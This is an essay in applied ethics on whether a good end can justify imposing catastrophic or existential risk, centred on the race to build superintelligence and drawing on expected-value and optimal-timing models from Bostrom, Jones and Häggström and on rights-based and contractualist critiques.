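# Whether a good end justifies accepting catastrophic risk, under moral uncertainty and in a race

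## The argument from a good end and the terms it needs

People who take a catastrophic risk on everyone's behalf usually defend it by citing the good they hope to achieve, and often add that a rival would take the risk if they did not. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large part of humanity or does comparable harm. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future. Whether a good end can justify such risks is part of the old argument about ends and means. The scale makes the question harder because the danger may fall on everyone alive, almost none of whom had a say. People also disagree about which moral theory should settle it. Most recent writing on the question concerns the race to build very capable AI. The main historical case is the first nuclear test, in July 1945.

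In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger in Häggström's example declines. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5. He notes three differences. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. Far more is at stake with the model, both in lives and in possible good. The driver also asks his passengers before taking the risk, while Altman does not ask the people his decision could affect.

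Some critics have likened building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) instead compares it to bypass surgery, with humanity as a patient who has advanced coronary artery disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a daily risk of death that starts small and keeps growing. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the operating table, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could prevent most of those deaths.

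In both stories, someone gambles with lives for a benefit, but refusing the gamble has different consequences. The passenger loses five minutes, while the patient dies of heart disease. The background hazard is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe that continues while one waits. It is close to zero in the taxi but high for the patient, which is his only reason for considering surgery. Another difference is that the patient risks only his own life, while the driver risks three others besides his own.

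### The defence in six premises

People seldom spell the defence out in full. It needs six claims.

1. The end is worth more than what the act puts at risk. A defender has to set the size of the good, and the chance of getting it, against the size of the harm and the chance of causing it.
2. Waiting would not secure the end more safely at a tolerable cost. If a few years' delay would bring the same good at a tenth of the danger, then the goodness of the end does not yet tell in favour of acting now.
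3. The act does not wrong the people it exposes to the risk. Even a large surplus of good over harm leaves open whether some of those people have a complaint of their own, for example that nobody sought their consent.
4. The case survives doubt about morality. The defender relies on moral claims at several points and may have some of them wrong, so the defence has to hold up for a person who takes rival moral views seriously.
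5. Restraint would not lower the risk, because rivals would go ahead. Dario Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, comes near to this when he describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "turbulent and inevitable". Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.
6. Whoever decides judges reliably. Somebody has to estimate the good, the danger and the likely conduct of rivals, and that somebody often has a stake in the answer.

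Most of these premises involve comparing a world where somebody takes the risk with a safer one where nobody does, but anyone who relies on the premise about rivals denies that the safer world is available. The premise about reliable judgement concerns the person rather than the act, so it can be false of a particular decision-maker even when taking the risk would turn out to be right. The following sections test the six premises roughly in the order listed.

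### Expected value and the three options

The usual tool for weighing an uncertain good against an uncertain harm is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed. Häggström supplies a small example. Suppose that a new AI model has one chance in a million of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that otherwise it kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is then

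8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 + 0 × 0.999999 = 8,000.

The figure of 8,000 deaths is an average, like one an insurer would calculate over many similar cases. In this case, either everyone dies or nobody does. The figure also covers only the harm. The expected value of releasing the model must also include the good it might do, measured in the same unit as the deaths. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which an act's expected good equals its expected harm. Acting has positive expected value below that probability and negative expected value above it. Bostrom calculates break-even risks for superintelligence, some of them very high.

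An expected value means little until one knows what the alternatives are. Someone in a position to take a catastrophic risk has three options:

- Launch: take the risky step now.
- Wait: take it later, when it is safer.
- Renounce: never take it.

For the taxi driver, these amount to jumping the bridge, letting the ship pass, and turning the car round for good. Bostrom begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching. He then lets the decision-maker choose a launch date, which introduces a trade-off, because precautions improve during a delay while people keep dying from ordinary causes. His patient faces the same trade-off, because a more skilful surgeon may become available next year but the disease continues in the meantime. Bostrom treats the launch as a single event for simplicity, but he grants that superintelligence might arrive through many small advances and deployments.

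Waiting and renouncing can be hard to tell apart in practice. In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. They propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, which would make them advocates of waiting. Conversely, he worries that governments might agree to a short pause and then never lift it.

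The three options also leave open how to launch. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) objects to picturing the building of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. It argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, such as how carefully a company trains a model and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Extra care usually takes time, so a developer who takes it is also waiting a little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, suggests that Amodei would slow down very little. He imagines a driver in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. He had first likened Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading the new essay.

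### Doubt about facts and doubt about morality

Nobody knows how likely a given AI system is to kill everyone. This is uncertainty about facts, which better evidence could in principle reduce. Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral theory or value is right, and even a person who knew every relevant fact could have it.

Suppose two people agree that launching carries a 5% risk of extinction and that, if it goes well, everyone alive will live three times as long. One takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who exist or who will exist whatever we choose. The other takes an impersonal view, which also counts the good of possible future people. Extinction would prevent all of those future lives, so the second person sees a far greater loss in the same 5% risk, and the two could disagree about the launch even if they shared every forecast. Bostrom works from the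 person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He notes that the danger of individual death stands out on the person-affecting view, and existential risk on the impersonal one.

Moral theories also differ over what makes an act right, and three families of them matter most for this defence.

Consequentialists judge an act by the value of its outcomes, and when those outcomes are uncertain, they commonly use expected value. In the taxi case, they would weigh five minutes for each passenger against a 1% chance of four deaths.

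In rights-based ethics, people have claims against certain kinds of treatment, such as being killed or put in serious danger, and a larger total benefit to others does not by itself cancel those claims. A rights theorist would ask whether the passengers had a claim not to be driven off a bridge, and whether they had waived it.

Contractualists ask whether the act fits a principle that nobody affected could reasonably reject. In the standard version, each person's objection is considered separately, so many small benefits to different people do not add up to match one very large complaint. The size of a complaint then depends on whether it is judged ex ante or ex post. Ex ante judgments are based on people's prospects before the outcome is known, when each passenger has a 99% chance of arriving five minutes early. Ex post judgments are based on how people actually end up, and in the bad case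 four people are dead, each with the strongest possible complaint.

A person who gives some credence to more than one of these theories needs a way to compare what they imply. Choiceworthiness is philosophers' term for how strongly a moral theory supports an option. For example, an option might be slightly choiceworthy under consequentialism but gravely wrong under a rights-based theory.

### Explaining, excusing and justifying

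When someone asks why a person took a terrible risk, the answer may be an explanation, an excuse or a justification. An explanation gives the causes or motives of the act. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but asks for less blame, for example because of coercion or ignorance that was nobody's fault. Someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong, all things considered.

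Suppose the taxi driver jumps the bridge. If his employer docks his pay for late arrivals, that explains the jump. If a gunman ordered him to do it, he has an excuse. If a passenger was bleeding to death and the only hospital was on the other side, he may have a justification.

Häggström suggests four explanations for why the leading AI companies carry on. Their leaders may think that someone else will build the technology if they do not, or that humanity will be better off if their own company reaches superintelligence first. They may be confident that they will solve alignment in time, that is, make AI systems pursue the aims their makers or users intend. They also face ordinary short-term pressure from the company and the market. Häggström thinks all four contribute, but warns that an explanation for a behaviour "is not automatically an excuse for it".

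The remark that a rival would have done it anyway can serve in any of the three roles. A developer might use it to describe the pressure she was under, or to plead that few people in her position would have resisted. She might also mean that her act was not wrong because her restraint would have left the world no safer. The six-premise defence depends on this last meaning, because it concludes that taking the risk is right.

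### AI developers as the live case

AI developers are the current example because they acknowledge the danger and build anyway. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Fortune, September 2026), Ruth Umoh described them as racing to make a technology more powerful while admitting it could be catastrophic. Häggström argues that ignorance cannot explain their conduct, since Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed an open letter on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, and Amodei has even put a percentage on the danger. Amodei gives much of the defence in one sentence of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, though he adds that building it too fast is reckless. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and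 his colleague Greg Brockman write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

These companies are also in a race, a contest in which arriving first brings a large advantage and precautions take time. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and that Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström finds one striking precedent for risking everything in the Manhattan Project, whose physicists went ahead with the first nuclear test before they had fully ruled out the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere.

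## How much risk a good end can outweigh, and when waiting is better

The simplest test of the first premise, that the good is large enough, counts everything in years of life. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. If the risk stayed at that level at every age, people would live for about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

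Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives an expected 1,400 × (1 − x) years and never launching gives 40, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

By this calculation, even a 95% chance of killing everyone is worth taking, because the remaining 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 people would otherwise have. The acceptable risk is this high only because the gain is so large. If success brought only 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved hard to treat, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

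Bostrom's general version uses m₀ for the yearly hazard of death before the launch, m₁ for the hazard after a successful one, and q₀ and q₁ for the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once beats never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the 97% limit rises to 98.6% and the 33% limit to 67%. The x in this formula is the chance that people die. Bostrom points out that some or all of humanity might survive a misaligned superintelligence, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment would be higher than these limits.

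### When extra years and extra wealth count for less

Few people would stake their lives on a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan if it lands heads. Bostrom mentions this as a sign that most of us value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth, whereas his first model values them equally. A typical estimate from health economists is that the value of a life grows as its length raised to the power 0.74. By that estimate, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. This lowers the launch-or-never limit only slightly, from 97% to 93%.

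Impatience matters much more. If a person discounts future years at 3% annually, simply because they lie in the future, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. Forty years of expected life shrink to 18 discounted years and 1,400 shrink to 33, which lowers the limit from 97% to 44%. The 97% limit depends on caring about the distant centuries of one's own life almost as much as about next year.

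Economists have long studied how quickly extra wealth loses its value. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) applied their standard tools to the choice of whether to adopt an AI technology that raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of the future's value without the technology to its value with the technology if nothing goes wrong. Bostrom's cut-off has the same form.

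The number that matters most in Jones's model is the curvature of utility, written γ, which measures how fast additional consumption loses value. With γ = 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. With γ above 1 there is a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. Jones starts from the observation that Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies a value of about $250,000 for a year of life, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. He then calculates the highest risk worth taking:

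| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Someone with γ = 3 should refuse a 3% risk of extinction even in return for infinite consumption, because people near the ceiling on utility gain little from consuming more and would lose a great deal by dying. At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1.

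The columns with halved mortality assume that AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The cut-offs then rise to between a quarter and a third even for cautious people, because longer lives and extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". On most of Jones's settings, the promise of riches is a weak reason to take more than a few per cent of risk, but the promise of a cure for ageing is a much stronger one, provided the cure arrives.

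As Jones lowers the discount rate towards zero, giving future generations more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls to nothing, because an endless future is at stake. When he adds the mortality gain, the cut-off instead climbs above 90%. He explains why with an example in which the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling everyone's lifespan would double the population in every future year, so a utilitarian who counts all those people equally would accept a risk of up to 50% to achieve it.

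So the impersonal view does not by itself favour caution, at least when the only options are to launch or never launch. Jones says two omissions could change his results. First, his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance of human extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same, but many people think extinction is worse. Second, the planner cannot delay. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling, and that calculations like his apply from then on.

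### Launching now against launching later

If waiting is possible, launching today has to be better than a safer launch later, not only better than never launching. A 30% risk might be well below the break-even risk and still be a bad choice if waiting a year would lower it to 26%.

To find the best date, suppose that the probability of catastrophe at launch starts at P₀ and falls at a constant proportional rate λ, so that after t years it is P = P₀e^(−λt). Suppose too that the background hazard stays at m a year, which makes the chance of surviving the wait e^(−mt). The chance of surviving to a successful launch at time t is then

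S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − P₀e^(−λt)).

Waiting slightly longer changes this chance at the rate

dS/dt = e^(−mt) × [λP − m(1 − P)].

The term λP is the safety gained per year of waiting. The term m(1 − P) is the yearly chance of dying in the meantime when a launch would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first is larger, and they become equal when

P = m/(m + λ).

This is the risk at which to launch. The wait until then is (1/λ) × ln[P₀(m + λ)/m] years, or zero if the starting risk is already below the threshold.

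Binder's 2021 model of deploying advanced AI has the same structure. In Bostrom's summary, it balances the background risk that accumulates while humanity waits against the one-off risk of the transition to superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success equals the background hazard rate. That condition is λP/(1 − P) = m, which rearranges to the threshold above.

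Suppose the starting risk is 30% and safety research halves it every five years, so that λ is 0.139. How long to wait then depends on what m measures. On a person-affecting view, m is the death rate of people alive today, about 2.5% a year if they have 40 years left on average. The threshold is then 15%, and the wait is about five years. On an impersonal view, m is the annual risk of extinction from other causes, because ordinary deaths do not end humanity's future. Nobody knows that risk, but with an illustrative 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.7% and the wait is about 27 years.

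| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today lives to see success | Chance that humanity survives to see success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| After 4.9 years | 15% | 75% | 84% |
| After 10 years | 7.5% | 72% | 92% |
| After 27 years | 0.7% | 51% | 97% |

On both views, waiting is better than launching now, but the best dates differ by two decades and the acceptable risks by a factor of about twenty. The row for ten years shows a possible compromise. Waiting that long, rather than until the date that is best for existing people, lowers each existing person's chance of living to see success by about three percentage points and raises humanity's chance of survival by about seven. Someone who mainly cares about people alive today, but gives some weight to humanity's future, therefore has good reason to wait well beyond five years.

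The two views disagree more about when to launch if safety progress is slower. If the risk halved only every 20 years, the person-affecting threshold would rise to 42%. The starting risk of 30% is already below that, so launching immediately would be best for existing people. On the impersonal view, the threshold would be 2.8%, and the wait would lengthen to about 68 years.

These results rest on strong simplifications. They assume that both rates are constant, although research can stall and a hazard can rise. They also assume that a successful launch ends the background hazard for good and that a failed one kills everyone. Most importantly, the formula puts no value on the years lived before the launch. This hardly matters for a prize as large as 1,400 years. When Bostrom counts those years, his version of the threshold becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ), which in the example gives 14.8% instead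 of 15.3%. The omission matters a lot if the prize is small. If success raised existing people's remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, they would do best to wait almost 13 years, until the risk had fallen to 5%.

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* considered delay from the impersonal view. According to his own later summary, it showed that even very long delays in technological development can be best on that view if they lower existential risk. Suppose that a good future would last a billion years, all equally valuable. A delay of ten million years would then waste 1% of it, which equals the expected loss from a one-percentage-point risk of losing the whole future. A delay of 27 years is negligible by comparison. On the impersonal view, waiting is limited by the danger that some other catastrophe will happen before the launch, or that the ability to launch will be lost.

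### Bostrom's launch dates

The 2026 paper covers many versions of the timing problem, all from a person-affecting view. The table below gives some of the optimal waiting times Bostrom calculated for his basic model, which has no discounting and values every year of life equally. In this model, superintelligence could be launched today.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
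|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

For a starting risk of 50% or 80%, the waits are longest in the middle rows. When safety improves very fast, waiting a couple of years brings most of the benefit. When it barely improves, waiting achieves little while people go on dying. Bostrom concludes that long delays are best only if the risk starts very high and safety research progresses at an intermediate pace.

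He also reports that discounting, better quality of life and diminishing value change the dates without overturning this basic pattern. His claim holds up well when safety improves quickly. With a starting risk of 50% that halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years in the basic model and stays between three and four years through all his adjustments. But the claim holds up badly when progress is slow. If the same starting risk falls by 1% a year, the basic model favours launching now. Discounting at 3% changes the answer to a wait of 29 years. Making life after the launch twice as good then changes it back to now, and letting extra years lose value changes it to 4.4 years. With slow progress on safety, the model can give almost any date, depending on how impatient people are and how good the future will be assumed to be.

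The waiting times also don't show how much danger remains on the chosen date. In Bostrom's version with all three adjustments, if the risk starts at 20% or more and falls by 10% a year, launching on the "optimal" date still carries an 18% to 22% risk that everyone dies. If the risk halves each year, about 4% remains. A date is optimal here when waiting longer would do existing people more harm than good, which can happen while launching is still extremely dangerous.

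#### Building quickly and pausing late

In the basic model, a year of safety research cuts the risk by the same proportion whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, because researchers cannot examine a superintelligent system before it exists. Once it exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns. He models this with the risk falling at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% for a year, then at 5% or 10% for five years, and at 2% after that.

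The best plan under these assumptions is usually a short pause between gaining the capability and deploying it. If the capability is five years away, the risk starts at 50% and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best pause is 1.3 years. That figure recurs in Bostrom's tables because the second period of fast progress ends at 1.3 years. Under the threshold formula, with a background hazard of 2.5%, waiting is worthwhile when the risk is above 8% and falling by 25% a year. The threshold rises to 33% when progress slows to 5% a year, so someone facing a risk between 8% and 33% should wait throughout the fast period and launch on the day it ends.

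Bostrom then allows the decision-maker to speed up the earlier stage as well. If the capability would normally take ten years and a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the best plan in his model is to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At his assumed rates of progress, the risk at launch would be about 26%.

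A late pause seems justified if a month of research on the finished system reduces the danger more than a month of research on its predecessors. The argument for hurrying towards the capability is weaker. It depends on a large burst of progress, whose size Bostrom assumes without measuring. It also depends on the developer holding back a finished system for over a year, which is hard to count on when competitors are a few months behind. A developer who hurries and then cannot pause takes on the danger of speed and loses the chance to do that research on the finished system.

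Researchers may also learn during the pause how dangerous their system is. Bostrom models a decision-maker who initially considers seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, equally likely and who runs a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and cuts the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk slightly.

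The gains from testing are small in all eight scenarios, partly because Bostrom's tests can identify a terrible system but can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

#### If the background hazard changes

The case for waiting weakens if the world grows more dangerous in the meantime. Bostrom suggests that AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between rival states until a major war breaks out. In his scenarios, doubling the death rate during the pause moderately shortens the best pause. As he summarizes it, a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a related argument about economic growth: humanity may be passing through a period when it can build doomsday technologies but is not yet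 rich enough to spend heavily on protection, so getting through it faster could raise the chance of long-term survival even if it adds danger in the short run.

Medical progress strengthens the case for waiting. If ordinary research cut people's yearly risk of death in the worked example by 90%, from 2.5% to 0.25%, the best launch date for existing people would move from five years away, with a launch risk of 15%, to about 20 years away, with a risk of 1.8%. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could postpone the best date considerably, although he doubts that they will arrive quickly. In his surgery analogy, they would be like drugs that kept the patient alive until a safer operation became available. Much of the case for an early launch rests on the claim that no such treatment is coming, but Bostrom only works out the effects of such a treatment and doesn't estimate how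 likely it is.

These models are simple enough to write on a page, but it is still easy to get wrong answers from them. Houlden extended the model in Jones's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) to include pauses. In August 2025 he posted a correction, because his code had settled on solutions that were better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause was best in some of the cases he had studied.

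### How a pause can go wrong, and what the models leave out

In all of these calculations, risk falls simply because time passes. Bostrom recognizes that waiting doesn't necessarily make things safer, and lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several concern who would continue the work, which may go underground or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift it from civilian companies to the military, where there would be less openness and safety research might be less competent. Signatories to an international agreement may cheat, or accuse one another of cheating.

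Others concern what happens after the pause. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI training is banned, progress could be explosive once the ban ends, and society would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. A pause that comes too early may look pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it is needed. If campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, the public may stop believing them. Bostrom also worries about badly designed rules that add paperwork without reducing danger, and about the powerful system of control that might be needed to enforce a pause.

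The last item on his list is the pause that never ends. Leaders could keep postponing a launch, he says, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. Even if each leader were perfectly consistent, the people with influence at any given time might be mostly healthy and not very old, with good personal reasons to leave the launch to their successors.

Most of the items on Bostrom's list are reasons to doubt that λ is positive during a pause. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the risk at launch may rise with time, and waiting would then not be worthwhile. This is a serious objection to a badly designed pause, but a weaker one to a pause that covers all the leading developers, or to a single developer using part of its lead for precautions, which Bostrom regards as relatively attractive. His list also gives no probabilities. He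 mentions a few ways a failed campaign for a pause might still do good, such as attracting more money to safety research, but he gives no similar list of ways a hurried launch could go wrong beyond the risk already in the model.

Bostrom says in his conclusion that his analysis "does not on its own imply" support for any particular policy. Nobody can simply set the date of superintelligence, and attempts to change it will have other effects. But he also offers the harbour motto there to readers who want a practical upshot, and he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that it is appropriate only from a person-affecting standpoint.

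Häggström is angry about this in *Full speed ahead!*, where he calls Bostrom's stated restriction to the person-affecting view "a kind of deniability clause". If readers find the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström thinks a philosopher is responsible for which view he works out first, particularly when there may be no chance to work out the others later. He fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper at face value.

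Häggström also complains that the paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another, but he expects it to roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren while a young man with ageing parents may prefer an earlier one. As Häggström points out, this covers only concern for people who are already alive. Many existing people also want humanity to continue after them, and this is as much their own wish as the wish to live longer. Häggström guesses that the average person, offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would not take the offer seriously. He cites no survey, so this is weak evidence about what people would accept. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which is a separate problem from the size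 of the risk.

The charge of evasion seems too harsh. Philosophers ordinarily work out the consequences of one moral view at a time, and Bostrom acknowledges the limitation in his title, which refers to "existing people". But Häggström is right on substance. Bostrom's calculation can be correct and still be a poor guide to what to do, because it leaves out the larger of two considerations. In the worked example above, changing the moral view lowered the acceptable risk from 15% to 0.7% and moved the launch date from five years away to 27.

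### Risks taken again and again

This section has so far treated the risk as occurring once, on launch day. But AI developers release new systems several times a year, and a small risk in each release adds up. In a 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that humanity could learn the answers to its greatest questions. He thought his own might be as high as 2%.

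Two per cent is low beside most of the figures in Bostrom's paper and close to Jones's results for cautious people who gain wealth but not longer lives. As a limit for each release, however, it would be very permissive. If every release carries an independent risk p, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk reaches 18% after ten releases, passes 50% after 35, and reaches 87% after 100, even though no single release exceeds the 2% limit. Aaronson's figure makes sense only as a limit on the total risk of the whole undertaking, since the answers he hopes for would come from all the releases together. To keep the total risk of 35 equally dangerous releases at 2%, each would have to carry a risk of less than 0.06%, or about one in 1,700.

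In a simpler model in Jones's paper, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. People with γ = 1 should run it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is about 4%. As people get richer they have more to lose, so a yearly risk that was worth taking at the start eventually stops being worth it. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not start at all, with either value of γ.

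That stopping rule compares each further year's risk with the further good that year brings. Under the same rule, a developer can use the cure for ageing to justify the thirtieth AI release only if that release makes the cure appreciably more likely or brings it closer. The total risk also depends heavily on whether each release is less dangerous than the last. If the first release carried a 2% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay under 4% however many followed.

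## What is owed to the people exposed to the risk

People who say that the end does not justify the means usually have in mind someone who harms a person to get something. A governor who executes an innocent man to calm a mob uses the man's death as a means, because the plan fails if he lives. Launching a superintelligence is different because nobody has to die for it to cure diseases, and if everyone dies, the project has failed. The catastrophe is a side effect that the developer foresees as possible and hopes to avoid. The saying applies more directly to things a developer might do along the way, such as misleading a regulator to stay ahead in the race.

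The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, distinguishes harm that an agent intends from harm that the agent only foresees. In its usual form, it allows an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to outweigh the bad. In the standard illustration, one bomber pilot attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill people who live nearby, while another attacks the people themselves to break the enemy's morale. The same number may die in both raids, but the doctrine allows only the attack on the factory, and only if destroying it is important enough to outweigh the deaths.

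A launch can meet the doctrine of double effect's conditions on intention and means, so that the developer is not using people's deaths to achieve its goal. The good must still outweigh the risk to meet the condition on proportion. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought the doctrine too easy on soldiers, who can always say that they never meant to kill the civilians. He added that soldiers must try to reduce the danger to civilians and accept sacrifices to do so. For an AI company, those sacrifices would be lost time and revenue. A company that could make its system much safer by waiting, but launches anyway to protect its market share, fails Walzer's condition even if it sincerely wants nobody to die.

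Walzer also wrote about people who deliberately break a moral constraint. In his 1973 essay on "dirty hands", a politician has to decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel leader who may know where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings across the city. Walzer thinks the politician may be right to give the order, but that he still does something wrong and should feel guilty. A developer who defends a launch in this way admits that it wrongs the people it endangers, but claims that the wrong is worth committing. This is a different claim from the third premise of the defence.

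Walzer argued that a government at war may override the rights of innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an exceptional kind. He thought Britain's position early in the Second World War, when it faced defeat by Nazi Germany, could justify bombing German cities. Most of the bombing, however, came after the emergency had passed, and he thought those later raids were unjustified.

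Death from ageing fits this test poorly, because it is a permanent condition of human life rather than a sudden threat. The threat of an authoritarian state reaching superintelligence first fits better, if it is close and launching would prevent it. But a developer who launches endangers the people it wants to save, whereas Britain endangered German civilians to save its own people. The exemption would also end if the rival state fell years behind.

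### A right against risk

People fairly clearly have a right not to be killed, but it is less clear what that right implies about acts that only might kill them. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* reports that Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm can be while imposing it still violates someone's rights.

If any probability of harming someone is enough to make an act wrong, ordinary life becomes impermissible, because even driving to the shops endangers pedestrians. Häggström points out that crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The paralysis argument* that it gets worse once we consider the distant future, because everyday actions have large effects that nobody can foresee.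 A strict constraint on doing harm therefore seems to imply that people should do as little as possible.

Judith Jarvis Thomson considered a right against high risks only. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems with this approach and with an alternative on which rights are not absolute but anyone who infringes one owes compensation. It concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can say how much risk is too much.

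Compensation can't address extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes limiting the risks people may impose to those whose harms they could realistically repair. No risk of extinction would pass this test, but given Häggström's remark about crossing the street, a very strict version would bring back the paralysis problem.

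The missing threshold matters less here. In a rich country, a person's yearly chance of dying in traffic is roughly one in ten thousand. A launch with a 15% risk of killing everyone is 1,500 times as dangerous, so it would exceed any threshold close to the risks people ordinarily impose on one another. Häggström declines to name his own limit, but he puts it far below the present risk from AI, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system.

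Driving is also a practice in which most people both impose risks and benefit from others' freedom to do so. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, bases his account on the rights of both those who impose risks and those who bear them. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and nearly everyone else only bears the risk. On Hansson's standard, the launch would need to benefit those people too, so a cure for ageing that only the rich could afford would not be enough.

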